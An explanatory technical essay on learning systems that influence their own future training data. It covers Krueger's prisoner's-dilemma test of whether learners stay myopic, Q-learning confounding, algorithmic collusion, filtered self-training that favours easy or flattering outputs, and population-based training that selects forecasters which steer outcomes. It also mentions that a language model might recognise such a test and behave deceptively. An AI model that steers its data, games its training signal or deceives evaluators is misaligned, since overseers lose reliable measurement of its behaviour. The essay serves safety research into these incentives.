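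In their image-classification version, the scorer has the same architecture as the main model but shares no parameters with it. The scorer's update estimates how the weights affect the main model's next step. The main model's update treats the weights as constants, so the gradient for choosing data reaches only the scorer. *Adaptive Training Distributions with Scalable Online Bilevel Optimization* (2023) describes the method as differentiating through one training step. *BLISS* (2025) uses a two-level method to choose pretraining data for language models, with validation data as a proxy for the later task.

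Some successors to Deep Adaptive Design also learn to interpret the results. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses one transformer with two outputs. The first chooses the next measurement, and the second estimates the unknown quantities or predicts results at other points. After each measurement, the reward for the first output is the increase in the log-probability that the second gives to the correct answer. A policy gradient trains the first output on this reward, and ordinary prediction loss trains the second. Both losses update the shared transformer, so the policy gradient also changes layers that the second output uses.

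The correct answers in ALINE do not depend on which measurements the selector picks, because the simulator draws the unknown quantities first and any points where the model must predict come from a separate distribution. In one experiment, ALINE had to estimate how often a person in a perception test makes mistakes through guessing or inattention. It chose very easy stimuli because an error on one is good evidence of inattention, and it gained nothing from the person's responses being predictable.

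*JADAI* (Bracher, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2025) uses the prediction loss to train the selector. A summary network condenses the results so far, a policy network uses the summary to choose the next measurement, and a third network estimates the unknown quantities. All three train on one loss, the error in those estimates after each measurement. The loss's derivative passes back through the simulated measurements to the policy. A stop-gradient on the summary where it enters the policy avoids long nested chains of derivatives. It also prevents training from shaping the summary to influence the next choice of measurement.

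They tested the method on handwritten digits, where the policy reveals six small patches and the network reconstructs the whole image. The policy first picked patches that distinguish one digit from another, then patches that filled in details. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the reconstructions scored 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.83 for an earlier method and 0.45 to 0.48 for the same networks with random patches. The choice of patches changes what the network sees but not the digit it has to reconstruct. If the loss had instead measured how well the network predicted the chosen patches, the same derivative would have pushed the policy toward the blank corners of the image.

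Other successors change the training objective or when the policy is trained. *Action-BED* (2026) trains the design policy together with a network that makes a later decision, and scores both by the loss from that decision. *Step-DAD* (2025) keeps refining the policy as results arrive from the real experiment.

Rewards that rely on a learned predictor still favor data that the predictor handles well. Huang and colleagues prove that their objective equals the true information gain minus the average gap between the predictor's estimated probabilities and the correct ones. Suppose one experiment would reveal 2.0 units of information, but the predictor's estimates from its results would have a gap of 0.5. That experiment scores 1.5, so the selector instead chooses one that reveals 1.6 units and has no gap. It collects less information because the predictor is more accurate on the second experiment's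 results. Training the predictor to be accurate on both kinds of result would close the gap, but the selector may stop choosing the first experiment before the predictor has been trained on enough of its results.

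## A reward predictor that uses the same parameters every round

A learner that uses the same parameters in every round can end up steering its future training data, even if the software never differentiates through the data. An update on today's example changes the parameters that also determined yesterday's output, so the learner can credit that output with data the output helped produce. Whether this happens depends on how the learner pools its records and how it uses the result.

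### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

Krueger and colleagues built a small test for this kind of behaviour, based on the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the test, a single learner plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers its reward in the current round by 0.5 and raises its reward in the next round by 1.

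| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. But in any given round, the learner's previous action is already fixed, and defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating. The learner cannot observe that previous action. A learner that counts only immediate reward should therefore defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

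One learner that sometimes failed used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that keeps an estimate, Q, of the value of each action. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general update, which moves the estimate towards the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of what will follow. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so only the immediate reward, r, remains. When the learner takes an action for the nth time, it updates that action's estimate by

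Q ← Q + (r − Q)/n

This update keeps Q equal to the average of all the rewards received for that action. It is also a step of gradient descent on the squared error (r − Q)², with a learning rate of 1/(2n), because the derivative of that error with respect to Q is −2(r − Q). The derivative treats r as a constant, even though the learner's previous action helped to determine it. Both premises of the argument about per-example gradient descent therefore hold.

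### How successive rounds become confounded

The learner picks the action with the higher estimate in 90% of rounds and picks at random in the other 10%. While cooperation has the higher estimate, it therefore cooperates 95% of the time. Its previous action was almost always cooperation too, and previous cooperation raises the reward for either choice. While defection has the higher estimate, the previous action was almost always defection.

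| Rounds included | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| A mostly cooperating phase | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| A mostly defecting phase | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Both phases, in equal numbers | −0.095 | −0.405 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating within each phase, but cooperating appears to earn 0.31 more when the learner pools the phases. This happens because 95% of the cooperations in the pooled data come from the phase with high rewards, and 95% of the defections come from the phase with low ones. The average reward for cooperating is 0.95 × (−0.05) + 0.05 × (−0.95) = −0.095. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The previous action is a confounder, meaning it affects the reward and is correlated with the current action.

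More exploration weakens the correlation. With phases of equal length, the reversal disappears once the learner acts at random in more than about 29% of rounds. If it always acted at random, the averages would be −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, which show the true difference.

A learner that explores during a cooperating phase does find that defecting earns more, but it soon goes back to cooperating. Suppose it has cooperated 900 times, with an average reward of −0.05, and defected 100 times, with an average of −0.055. It now defects at random after a cooperation and earns 0.5, which raises the average for defecting to −0.0495. Defecting now has the higher average, so the learner deliberately defects again. This time its previous action was a defection, so it earns −0.5 and the average for defecting falls to −0.0539. That is below the average for cooperating, so the learner goes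 back to cooperating after a single deliberate defection. It earns −1 for that first cooperation, but the average over 901 cooperations falls only to −0.0511, so it keeps cooperating.

The market agency from the earlier examples could fall into the same pattern. Suppose its forecasts calm the next day's market, and it publishes either 0 or 0.5 each day. Publishing 0.5 raises that day's expected loss by 0.25 and lowers the next day's by 0.5, so the increase is half the reduction, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that the agency tracks the average same-day loss for each forecast and usually publishes the one with the lower average. Pooled over two equal phases, the average loss would be 0.80 for publishing 0.5 and 0.95 for publishing 0. The agency would keep publishing 0.5, the inaccurate forecast, even though it never credited any forecast with the next day's loss.

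### What the experiment found

In 10 of 30 runs, Krueger and colleagues' learner came to cooperate most of the time. In the cooperative runs that they plot in detail, it cooperated in roughly 80–90% of rounds, and its estimates for cooperating and defecting both hovered around −0.07. Under the reward table, a learner that cooperates in a fraction p of rounds earns (p − 1)/2 per round on average, so −0.07 corresponds to cooperating 86% of the time, which fits the plots. In the other 20 runs, the estimates ended at about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting, close to the values for a permanent defecting phase.

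These results required a special starting point. The researchers gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, with a reward of −0.5, and set the previous action to cooperation. Without such a start, the learner always came to defect. Judging by the reward table, this is probably because a learner whose first cooperation follows a defection begins with an estimate of −1 for cooperating, which is lower than any reward for defecting. It then cooperates only when exploring, usually after another defection, so the estimate has little chance to recover. With the special start, a first cooperation earns 0 and the learner's estimate for defecting is already low.

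Krueger and colleagues extended some of the standard 3,000-round runs to 50,000 rounds and still saw cooperation, but they had no proof that it would last forever. They also tried rotating learners between copies of the environment after every round, so that a learner's reward depended on what another learner had done there. With rotation, no learner cooperated most of the time. Rotation breaks the link between a learner's own successive actions, and the confounding explanation depends on that link.

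### Sharing parameters is not enough

A second learner in the same test had only one parameter, which set its probability of defecting in every round. It used REINFORCE, the score-function method, and also counted only immediate reward. Without an outer loop, it almost always passed the test. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published code to replicate parts of this experiment.

This learner also uses the same parameter every round, but each update uses only the latest round and the current policy (the rule for choosing actions, here a single probability). While the policy stays roughly the same, yesterday's action and today's are almost independent. If the learner cooperated yesterday with probability q, today's expected reward is q − 0.5 for defecting and q − 1 for cooperating. Defecting is better by 0.5 for any q, so the average update always makes defection more likely.

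Sharing parameters across rounds therefore doesn't by itself reward steering. It correlates what the learner did before with what it does now. This misleads the Q-learner because it pools data from times when it behaved differently, doesn't know its previous action, and chooses by comparing the pooled averages. If it kept separate averages for rounds after a cooperation and rounds after a defection, it would learn the four numbers in the reward table and always defect. The original market agency is instead safe because it never compares the records of rival forecasts.

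The experiment shows that the argument's conclusion is too strong as worded. When two cooperations occur in a row, the first raises the second one's reward from −1 to 0. The update credits that reward to cooperating, and since both rounds use the same estimate, the first cooperation gets credit for data that it caused. Demski noticed this gap between the argument's premises and its conclusion.

A large network could make the same mistake. Deep Q-learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. *Testing for Coordination Failures* describes training this network on batches of stored past experience. If that experience mixes phases and omits the previous action, a network that fits it accurately will reproduce the misleading averages, and more capacity will help only if the network also receives the missing information.

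### The same effect between two learners

Economists have studied a closely related effect because it could allow pricing software to keep prices high without any agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyses two Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each starts with two dollars and can invest them in a pool, which is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and then split equally. With g at 1.8, each earns 3.6 if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets 1.8 and the other player 3.8. A player always earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, but in simulations with large values of g the learners invested most of the time.

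Here the confounder is the other player's action. The learners explore independently, but they tend to switch between cooperation and defection at nearly the same time, so each one mostly records the payoff from cooperating when the other cooperates and from defecting when the other defects. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling" and attribute it to estimation error. The learners cannot be retaliating, because they have no memory of past play.

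For learners that start with identical estimates and make many small updates, they prove that cooperation disappears once the share of random actions reaches

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

This threshold is 67% when g is 1.8. Krueger's game has the same ratio of costs to benefits as this one when g is 4/3, which gives a threshold of 29%, matching the calculation with equal phases above. Below the threshold, the starting estimates determine whether the learners end up defecting or spend at least half their time cooperating. Krueger's learner also depended heavily on its starting point, although the theorem does not strictly cover that game, which has only one player.

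Banchio and Mantegazza also identify a remedy. Coupling arises because a learner updates its estimate for a rarely played action more slowly, so an outdated value can persist for a long time. Algorithms that update every action's estimate at the same speed learn not to play dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other player does. A learner can update this way if it is told what the action it did not take would have earned. In Krueger's game, the reward for defecting would be 0.5 higher in every such comparison, whatever the sequence of phases.

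Later work has extended the result and questioned how long the cooperation lasts. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) simulates learners that explore at different rates. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) argues that collusion between Q-learners without memory is certain to break down eventually, though perhaps slowly. The cooperation in the 50,000-round runs may therefore be temporary.

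### Estimation error or optimisation?

Economists disagree about how to interpret high prices set by learning algorithms. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes algorithms that learn genuinely collusive strategies from "spurious" collusion, which can appear even where real collusion is impossible by design. Lambin, an economist at ESSEC Business School, attributes the high prices in this literature to simultaneous learning and considers even the apparent punishments for price cuts spurious. Dou et al. (2025) simulated traders that use reinforcement learning and found that they reach collusive outcomes through two mechanisms. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, one is a systematic but profitable learning bias that the researchers call "artificial stupidity".

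In Krueger's test, there is a strong case for calling cooperation an error, because the learner is supposed to estimate which action earns more reward now, and it gets this wrong. Cooperation also doesn't reduce the loss that the gradient steps act on. Based on the reported estimates, the average squared error of the reward predictions is about 0.09 for a learner that mostly cooperates and about 0.05 for one that defects except when exploring. The cooperating learner earns more reward, but its training data are harder to predict because they mix good and bad rounds.

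One could reply that the pooled averages are accurate, since rounds in which the learner cooperates do have higher rewards. Cooperating is therefore good news about the reward, even though it doesn't cause it. Evidential decision theory recommends choosing the action that would be the best news, and philosophers test this advice on Newcomb's problem. In that problem, someone puts a million dollars in a closed box only if they predict that you will take just that box and leave a second one containing a thousand dollars. Taking both boxes always adds a thousand dollars, but people who take only the closed box tend to end up richer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that deliberately treat their own action as evidence about another player's. It gives conditions under which two such agents, if their past actions have always matched, both cooperate from some point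 on.

That defence does not apply well to Krueger's learner. Once a learner has access to its previous action, its current action gives no further evidence about the previous one, so evidential reasoning about the immediate reward also favours defecting. The cooperation depends on the learner lacking this information, which it could have recorded.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study Q-learning and similar methods when rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its action. They prove that if exploration continues but fades over time, and the estimates become accurate, the learner can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, one where every action it takes is the best available given that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that always takes one box earns 10 but could earn 15 by taking both, so only taking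 both boxes is ratifiable. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites this result as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions.

Krueger's game has nearly the same structure, since the previous action is a draw from the learner's policy while the policy stays the same. Defecting is then the only ratifiable policy, so a Q-learner with fading exploration could not settle on cooperation, though it might still cooperate in almost every round. Bell and colleagues also study learners that never settle, and prove that any actions they keep taking with a positive long-run frequency must yield the same reward when played all the time. Cooperating all the time yields 0 and defecting all the time yields −0.5, so a learner cannot keep taking both actions with positive long-run frequency. Their conditions do not rule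 out a learner whose share of cooperation approaches 100% while it keeps switching briefly to defection.

A developer would fix an error and a trained incentive in different ways. More exploration, a record of the previous action, or feedback on the action not taken would correct the Q-learner's mistake. None of these would remove an incentive that reaches the parameters through a derivative, as in backpropagation through time. Until someone corrects the mistake, though, the Q-learner behaves just as it would if training had rewarded it for improving its future data.

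### A proposal to test language models

In 2023 Krueger proposed using the prisoner's dilemma test to check whether large language models are consequence-blind in janus's sense. The test was designed for learning algorithms, so it is unclear how to tell a finished model what to maximise. A prompt could explain the rewards, but the result might depend on the wording. The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the game with reinforcement learning that counts only immediate reward. Krueger gave no results with the proposal, but wrote that he would treat cooperation after such training as fairly strong evidence that the model was malign, and would advise extreme caution, including not deploying it.

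A language model might also cooperate because its training text contains many examples of people planning ahead, which it imitates. A participant in the discussion of the proposal suggested running the test far from the training data, for example in an invented language, where simple imitation would be less likely. Krueger also noted that the paper describing the game is probably in the model's training data, so a capable model might recognise the game and behave deceptively.

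The Q-learning result is another reason to hesitate before calling a cooperating model malign. If the fine-tuning method learns reward estimates from a store of past rounds, confounding alone could produce cooperation. Fine-tuning with policy gradients on fresh rounds would make cooperation easier to interpret, and so would including the model's previous action in every prompt.

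## A model retrained on its own filtered outputs

Developers often improve a language model by having it answer many questions, discarding the wrong answers and training it to predict the correct ones. Each training example is a fixed piece of text, and the filter doesn't have to be differentiable, unlike the soft rules for choosing experiments. Yet the average update makes the model's outputs more likely to pass the filter. If outputs pass because of their effects, training rewards the model for producing those effects.

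### Why imitating kept outputs raises the keep rate

Let π(y) be the probability that the model with parameters θ produces the output y, and let k(y) be the probability that the filter keeps y. The share of outputs that pass, the keep rate, is

K(θ) = Σ k(y) π(y)

The developer samples an output. If the filter keeps it, the developer takes the usual step for predicting it, in the direction ∇ log π(y). Dropped outputs leave the parameters unchanged. The average step weights each direction by the chance of sampling y and the chance of keeping it:

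average update = Σ π(y) k(y) ∇ log π(y)

The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity, so this equals

Σ π(y) k(y) ∇π(y) / π(y)

The two factors of π(y) cancel, which leaves

Σ k(y) ∇π(y)

The filter does not depend on θ, so the derivative can move outside the sum:

∇ Σ k(y) π(y) = ∇K(θ)

The average update is therefore the gradient of the keep rate. This is the score-function estimator with a reward of 1 for a kept output and 0 for a dropped one. Premise 2 holds on every example, but premise 1 is the weak point because the filter helps determine how the parameters change.

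Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, apply the identity to language models trained on answers graded right or wrong. They show that the objective depends on whether the developer averages over all outputs or only the kept ones. If the average includes dropped outputs as zeros, the objective is the probability of a correct answer. If it includes only kept outputs, the update is ∇K/K and the objective is the logarithm of that probability. The two objectives have the same optimum for a single question, but across several questions the logarithm gives more weight to hard ones, because it divides each question's gradient by the model's success rate on it. In both versions the model must already succeed sometimes, since the filter cannot keep an answer that the model never produces.

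### Two outputs

Suppose a model produces A or B with equal probability, and a filter keeps A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.3. As in the choice between two experiments, a score s sets the probability of A, and the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The average update is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.15

The keep rate is 0.3 + 0.6p, where p is the probability of A. Its derivative with respect to s is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.15.

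Developers usually refit the model to a whole batch of kept outputs before sampling again. A passes the filter three times as often as B, so each refit triples the odds of A relative to B.

| Refits | Share of A | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.879 |

With a complete refit, the keep rate rises each round by the variance of k(y) across the model's outputs, divided by the current keep rate. In the first round, the increase is 0.09/0.60 = 0.15. The increases shrink as the model's outputs become more alike.

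The same process can train the market agency's model to steer prices. Suppose again that the agency publishes either 0 or 0.5, and that publishing 0.5 halves the variance of the next day's price movement. To keep the records clean, an editor discards every forecast that preceded a movement larger than 1, then retrains the model to imitate the rest. If movements follow a normal distribution, the editor keeps 68% of the forecasts of 0 and 84% of the forecasts of 0.5. After ten refits, the share of forecasts that are 0.5 has risen from 50% to 89%, whereas training on prices drove the forecast to 0.

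### Fixed data and fresh samples

The identity is exact only while the samples come from the current model. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens when a developer keeps training on one filtered dataset. Let π₀ be the model that wrote the data. The keep rate of a new model π is the average, over the old model's outputs, of k(y) times the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). Any positive number u is at least 1 + ln u. Substituting the ratio for u gives

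K(θ) ≥ Σ π₀(y) k(y) ln π(y) + constant

Training on the kept outputs maximises the right-hand side, so it raises a lower bound on the keep rate. The derivation assumes that π₀ could have produced any output the new model π produces. The bound is exact when π equals π₀ and loosens as π moves away from π₀. For the two-output model after one refit, the bound is 0.68 and the true keep rate is 0.75.

In Qin and Springenberg's example, an agent picks one of two levers at random. The left lever gives a reward half the time and the right lever always does, so right pulls make up two thirds of the successes. A model trained on those successes pulls right two thirds of the time and averages a reward of 5/6, compared with 3/4 for the random agent and 1 for the best policy. Further training on the same data would not change this average. If the developer instead collected new pulls from the model after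 each round of training and retrained on the successes, the average would rise to 0.9 and then 0.944.

Qin and Springenberg get a similar effect from old data by reweighting it. They multiply the loss on each kept example by its probability under a recent copy of the model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the data. In the lever example, this recovers the best policy. They also trained a language model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 curated solutions. It scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary training on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. This result is also only indirect evidence about self-training, because a Gemini model wrote the solutions and the researchers had to substitute their own starting model's probabilities for Gemini's.

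*RL's Razor* (2025) proves a closer correspondence for fresh samples. With a yes-or-no reward, policy gradient training amounts to repeatedly filtering the current model's outputs and then moving the model towards the ones that passed.

Some developers restart from the original model in each round. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, fine-tunes the same base model each round on a growing collection of verified action sequences, to avoid drift in the optimisation. A restart discards the old parameters, but selection still affects the new model through its training data. Suppose the two-output developer restarts every round and pools equal numbers of kept outputs from all rounds so far. A's share still rises, to 0.75, 0.825 and then 0.861, but more slowly than before.

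### Many generations of curated outputs

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies the same loop when the filter is a person's choice. For example, image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for a prompt, the user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures end up in public datasets. In the paper's model, the generator produces several candidates, and a user picks candidate x with probability proportional to eʳ⁽ˣ⁾, where r is a reward that measures the user's taste. The next generator fits the picks exactly.

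With very many candidates, each round multiplies the probability of x by a factor proportional to eʳ⁽ˣ⁾. In the two-output example, a reward difference of 1.1 would triple the odds of A, raising its share from 0.5 to 0.75. With only two candidates at a time, its share would rise to only 0.625.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of eʳ rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. If the reward has an upper limit and the first generator sometimes reaches it, the generators converge on the outputs with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises a learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They also show that, in the limit of many candidates, t rounds of curation have the same result as this method with a penalty weight of 1/t. The generator needs no access to the reward function or to the rejected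 pictures.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images and the filter kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's probability for its most likely class. This filter was not designed to favour any class, but the class proportions became more and more uneven. The second test resembles steering more closely than the first, because the generator's later training data became easier to classify.

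Adding real data limits the collapse. When two thirds of the training images were real, the class proportions stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Similarly, if two thirds of the two-output model's data come from a fixed source with equal numbers of A and B, A's share settles at 61% instead of approaching 100%.

Three studies from 2026 change the assumption of one model and one fixed reward function. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) filter outputs with one of two reward functions chosen at random, the first with probability q. If each function gives low rewards to the outputs the other rates highest, the model converges to a mixture in which the first function's top-rated outputs have a share close to q. This happens because users pick exactly one output from every batch, so each reward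 function supplies a fixed share of the training data. A filter that judged outputs one by one would not guarantee those shares. It would keep each output at its average rate across the two reward functions, and the output with the highest average would take over.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users' tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. Without real data, any output can take over completely if it has a large enough early lead in both the model and users' tastes. With enough real data, the system ends at the same point wherever it starts.

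When tastes drift like this, the filter depends on the model's parameters, and the gradient of the keep rate has two terms:

∇K = Σ k(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇k(y)

Filtered training supplies only the first. The second, which measures how the keep rate changes as the model alters its users' tastes, is missing for the same reason that the data part was missing for the agency. Training therefore rewards an output for flattering the person judging it, which raises that output's own k(y), but not for changing how people will judge later outputs. Users' tastes may still drift anyway.

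*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) considers two models that train on each other's outputs. For an isolated model, more curation always brings it closer to users' preferences in the long run. With two models, curating one model's data changes what the other produces, and those outputs return as training data for the first. The paper shows that this feedback can weaken the benefit of curation or reverse it. So the identity gives the direction of an update on the model's own current outputs, but not where a system of several models will end up.

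### When the world supplies the answer

The cancellation in the derivation occurs only if the training target is the model's own output. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that ordinary fine-tuning uses a fixed data source independent of the model. A laboratory model is an intermediate case because it influences which questions arise but does not produce the answers.

Suppose a model asks question x with probability π(x), and the world returns answer y with probability w(y|x). The model also has a forecast q(y|x) for each possible answer. A filter keeps the pair with probability k(x, y), and the developer trains the forecast on the answers that pass. The average update is

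Σ π(x) w(y|x) k(x, y) ∇ log q(y|x)

The answers come from w, but the derivative is of log q, so nothing cancels. The probability of asking question x is only a constant weight, and no update rewards the model for choosing questions whose answers pass the filter. If the forecast and the choice of questions share parameters, training one can still change the other as a side effect.

The filter can still bias the forecasts. If the solar-cell laboratory discarded every measurement of material B below 12%, the forecast for B would settle at about 15.9% instead of 15%, assuming normally distributed measurements. This error in the forecast for B does not train the model to favor one material over another.

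Now suppose the developer also trains the model to write the questions that passed. The update for this part is

Σ π(x) w(y|x) k(x, y) ∇ log π(x)

Here π(x) does cancel, and the sum is the gradient of the keep rate. That rate depends on the world's answers, so training rewards the model for the effects of its questions. A developer could create this incentive by accident, because a language model's question and the world's answer often appear in the same document, and a program that computes the loss on every token trains the model on both.

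One example is a system that proposes hypotheses, has a laboratory test them, and trains on the confirmed ones. The experiments are real, but the training target is the model's own text, so training raises the probability of confirmation, which either better science or safer guesses would do. Suppose 80% of the hypotheses are bold and experiments confirm 20% of them, while the rest are nearly trivial and experiments confirm 95% of those. After three refits, trivial hypotheses make up 96% of the output. The confirmation rate has risen from 35% to 92%, although no hypothesis of either kind has become more likely to be true. A hypothesis about consumer behaviour could also be confirmed because publishing it made it come true.

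Outside checks alone do not prevent this. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes filtering by proof checkers and software tests as a highly reliable way to produce training data, in contrast to recycling a model's outputs without an external signal. A proof checker keeps false proofs out of the data, but if the model also chooses the theorems, easy ones will pass more often. Davis and Recht's setting avoids the problem by drawing questions from a fixed collection, so the model can raise its success rate only by answering them better. A hypothesis-writing system could instead train on every experimental result, including refutations, and leave its own hypotheses out of the loss.

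### Model-written text in pretraining data

Developers collect most pretraining data from the web, and text from language models now makes up a noticeable part of it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Pew Research Center found strong signs of AI authorship on only about 10% of a random sample of pages in July, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). The first estimate corrects for its detector's errors, which may explain some of the difference.

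The share is higher among recent pages. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) puts it at over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of pages have a date, and the dated pages are not a random subset. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate of around half for new articles, which has barely changed since early 2025.

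If the model's outputs enter the training data regardless of their content, k(y) is the same for every output, so the keep rate is constant and its gradient is zero. In the two-output example, half the samples push the score up by 0.5 and half push it down by 0.5. Training on unfiltered outputs therefore does not, on average, make any output more common, including outputs that make later text easier to predict.

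Even without a filter, retraining can change the model through chance. Suppose a developer refits the two-output model every round to 100 unfiltered samples. If one batch contains 53 A's, the next model produces A 53% of the time, and the following batch varies around that. After enough rounds, one output disappears permanently. The data are then perfectly predictable, but A and B were equally likely to survive. A would still survive only half the time if the text after A were usually easier to predict than the text after B.

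Researchers call severe losses of this kind model collapse. Rare patterns disappear first, because a finite sample often misses them. Real data counteract the loss. Ferbach and colleagues prove that unfiltered retraining converges to the best fit if it starts near that fit, each round also includes real data, and the model can fit those data closely enough. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) pairs each self-trained model with a control that receives the same amount of training on fresh real text, to separate the effect of generated text from that of further training.

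Text on the web has usually been filtered, because people choose which outputs to publish and which to copy and link to. Ferbach and colleagues conclude that a growing share of curated model output on the web will automatically tune future models to the preferences behind the curation. The size of the effect depends on how much of the data comes from earlier versions of the same model. If a tenth of the two-output model's data were its own filtered outputs and the rest were evenly split between A and B, A's share would settle at 53%.

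People may also change how they write after reading a model's text. Their writing then becomes a training target that the model did not produce, and the update does not credit the model for having influenced it.

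## Predictors selected by an outer loop

Developers filter whole models as well as single outputs. They train several versions, compare their scores and keep the best. This outer loop can run automatically during training, or a person can run it by deciding which version to release. Either way, premise 1 of the argument fails, because something other than a gradient step determines which parameters are kept. If a version's score depends on data that it influenced, the comparison can favor steering even when every gradient step pushes against it.

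Suppose the market agency compares two versions of its forecaster, one that publishes 0 and one that publishes 0.5, and a higher forecast again calms the market on the same day. Which version scores better depends on the prices the agency uses to compare them.

| Prices used to score the forecasts | Loss for 0 | Loss for 0.5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecast's own market | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
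| A record from days when the agency published 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| A record from days when the agency published 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

On a shared record, the variance is the same for both forecasts, so the accurate one wins by 0.25. If each forecast is used in its own market, the forecast of 0.5 wins because halving the variance also improves its score. The agency doesn't need a derivative or a theory of how the market reacts, because the scores already include the reaction.

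In an online discussion of self-fulfilling predictions, the original poster imagined a predictor that forecasts the video feed from an AI laboratory, where researchers act on its forecasts, and argued that it would learn to output whichever self-fulfilling forecast scored best. A commenter replied that this depends on the learning algorithm. Trying many random parameter settings and keeping the best would have this effect, but gradient learning would not necessarily, since it only improves predictions locally. The original poster agreed about random search and later withdrew the general argument. If a model gives outcome A a probability of 70% and B 30%, and the outcomes then occur at those rates, gradient training does not push the model towards B, even if B is easier to predict.

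Gradient descent moved the newspaper's forecast of a bank run to 10% or 90%. A random search with enough trials to measure each forecast's average error would instead settle near 100%, where a run is most likely.

### Population-based training

Population-based training automates the outer loop. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard et al., 2017) introduced it to tune hyperparameters, the settings that gradient descent does not adjust, such as the learning rate.

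1. Train many learners in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own settings.
2. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, score every learner.
3. Replace the parameters and settings of the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth.
4. Change the settings at random, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and resume training.

The score used for selection does not have to be differentiable or match the training loss. For translation models, Jaderberg and colleagues used BLEU, a measure of translation quality, on a fixed set of news texts that the models could not affect. For game-playing agents, they used recent rewards from games that each agent's own actions had shaped. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so a developer could also use it to score forecasters on data that the forecasters influenced.

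*Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that an outer loop of this kind can give a learner an incentive to shift its own data. The longer 2020 paper adds that population-based training has unusual control over the result because it copies parameters as well as settings, so it can directly preserve parameters that cause a shift.

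### A supervised test with two targets

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a learner that forecasts two numbers at every step. Both numbers average 0, so the accurate forecast for each is 0. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first also varies, except that it is exactly 0 whenever the learner's previous forecast for the second number was above 0.5.

Suppose the first number's variance is normally 1. Accurate forecasts then have an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. If the learner always forecasts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number, its error on that number rises to about 1.25, but its error on the first falls to 0. Steering therefore lowers the total error by about 0.75.

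Gradient descent still moves the second forecast towards 0. Backpropagating through the environment would not change this, because the variance jumps at a threshold and has a derivative of zero everywhere else.

In the experiments, learners trained with plain gradient descent almost never learned to steer. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training to tune the learning rate, scoring each learner by its loss on the last step of each interval. The learners then often steered, and did so more often when the population was large and the interval short. The loss function and the environment had not changed.

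Krueger and colleagues attribute the effect of population size to outliers. A simple calculation supports this. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves the second forecast a fifth of the way towards the latest outcome, so the forecast fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of one third and is above 0.5 about 7% of the time. If learners fluctuate independently, a population of ten has no learner above 0.5 half the time, while a population of 1,000 has about 67 for the outer loop to copy.

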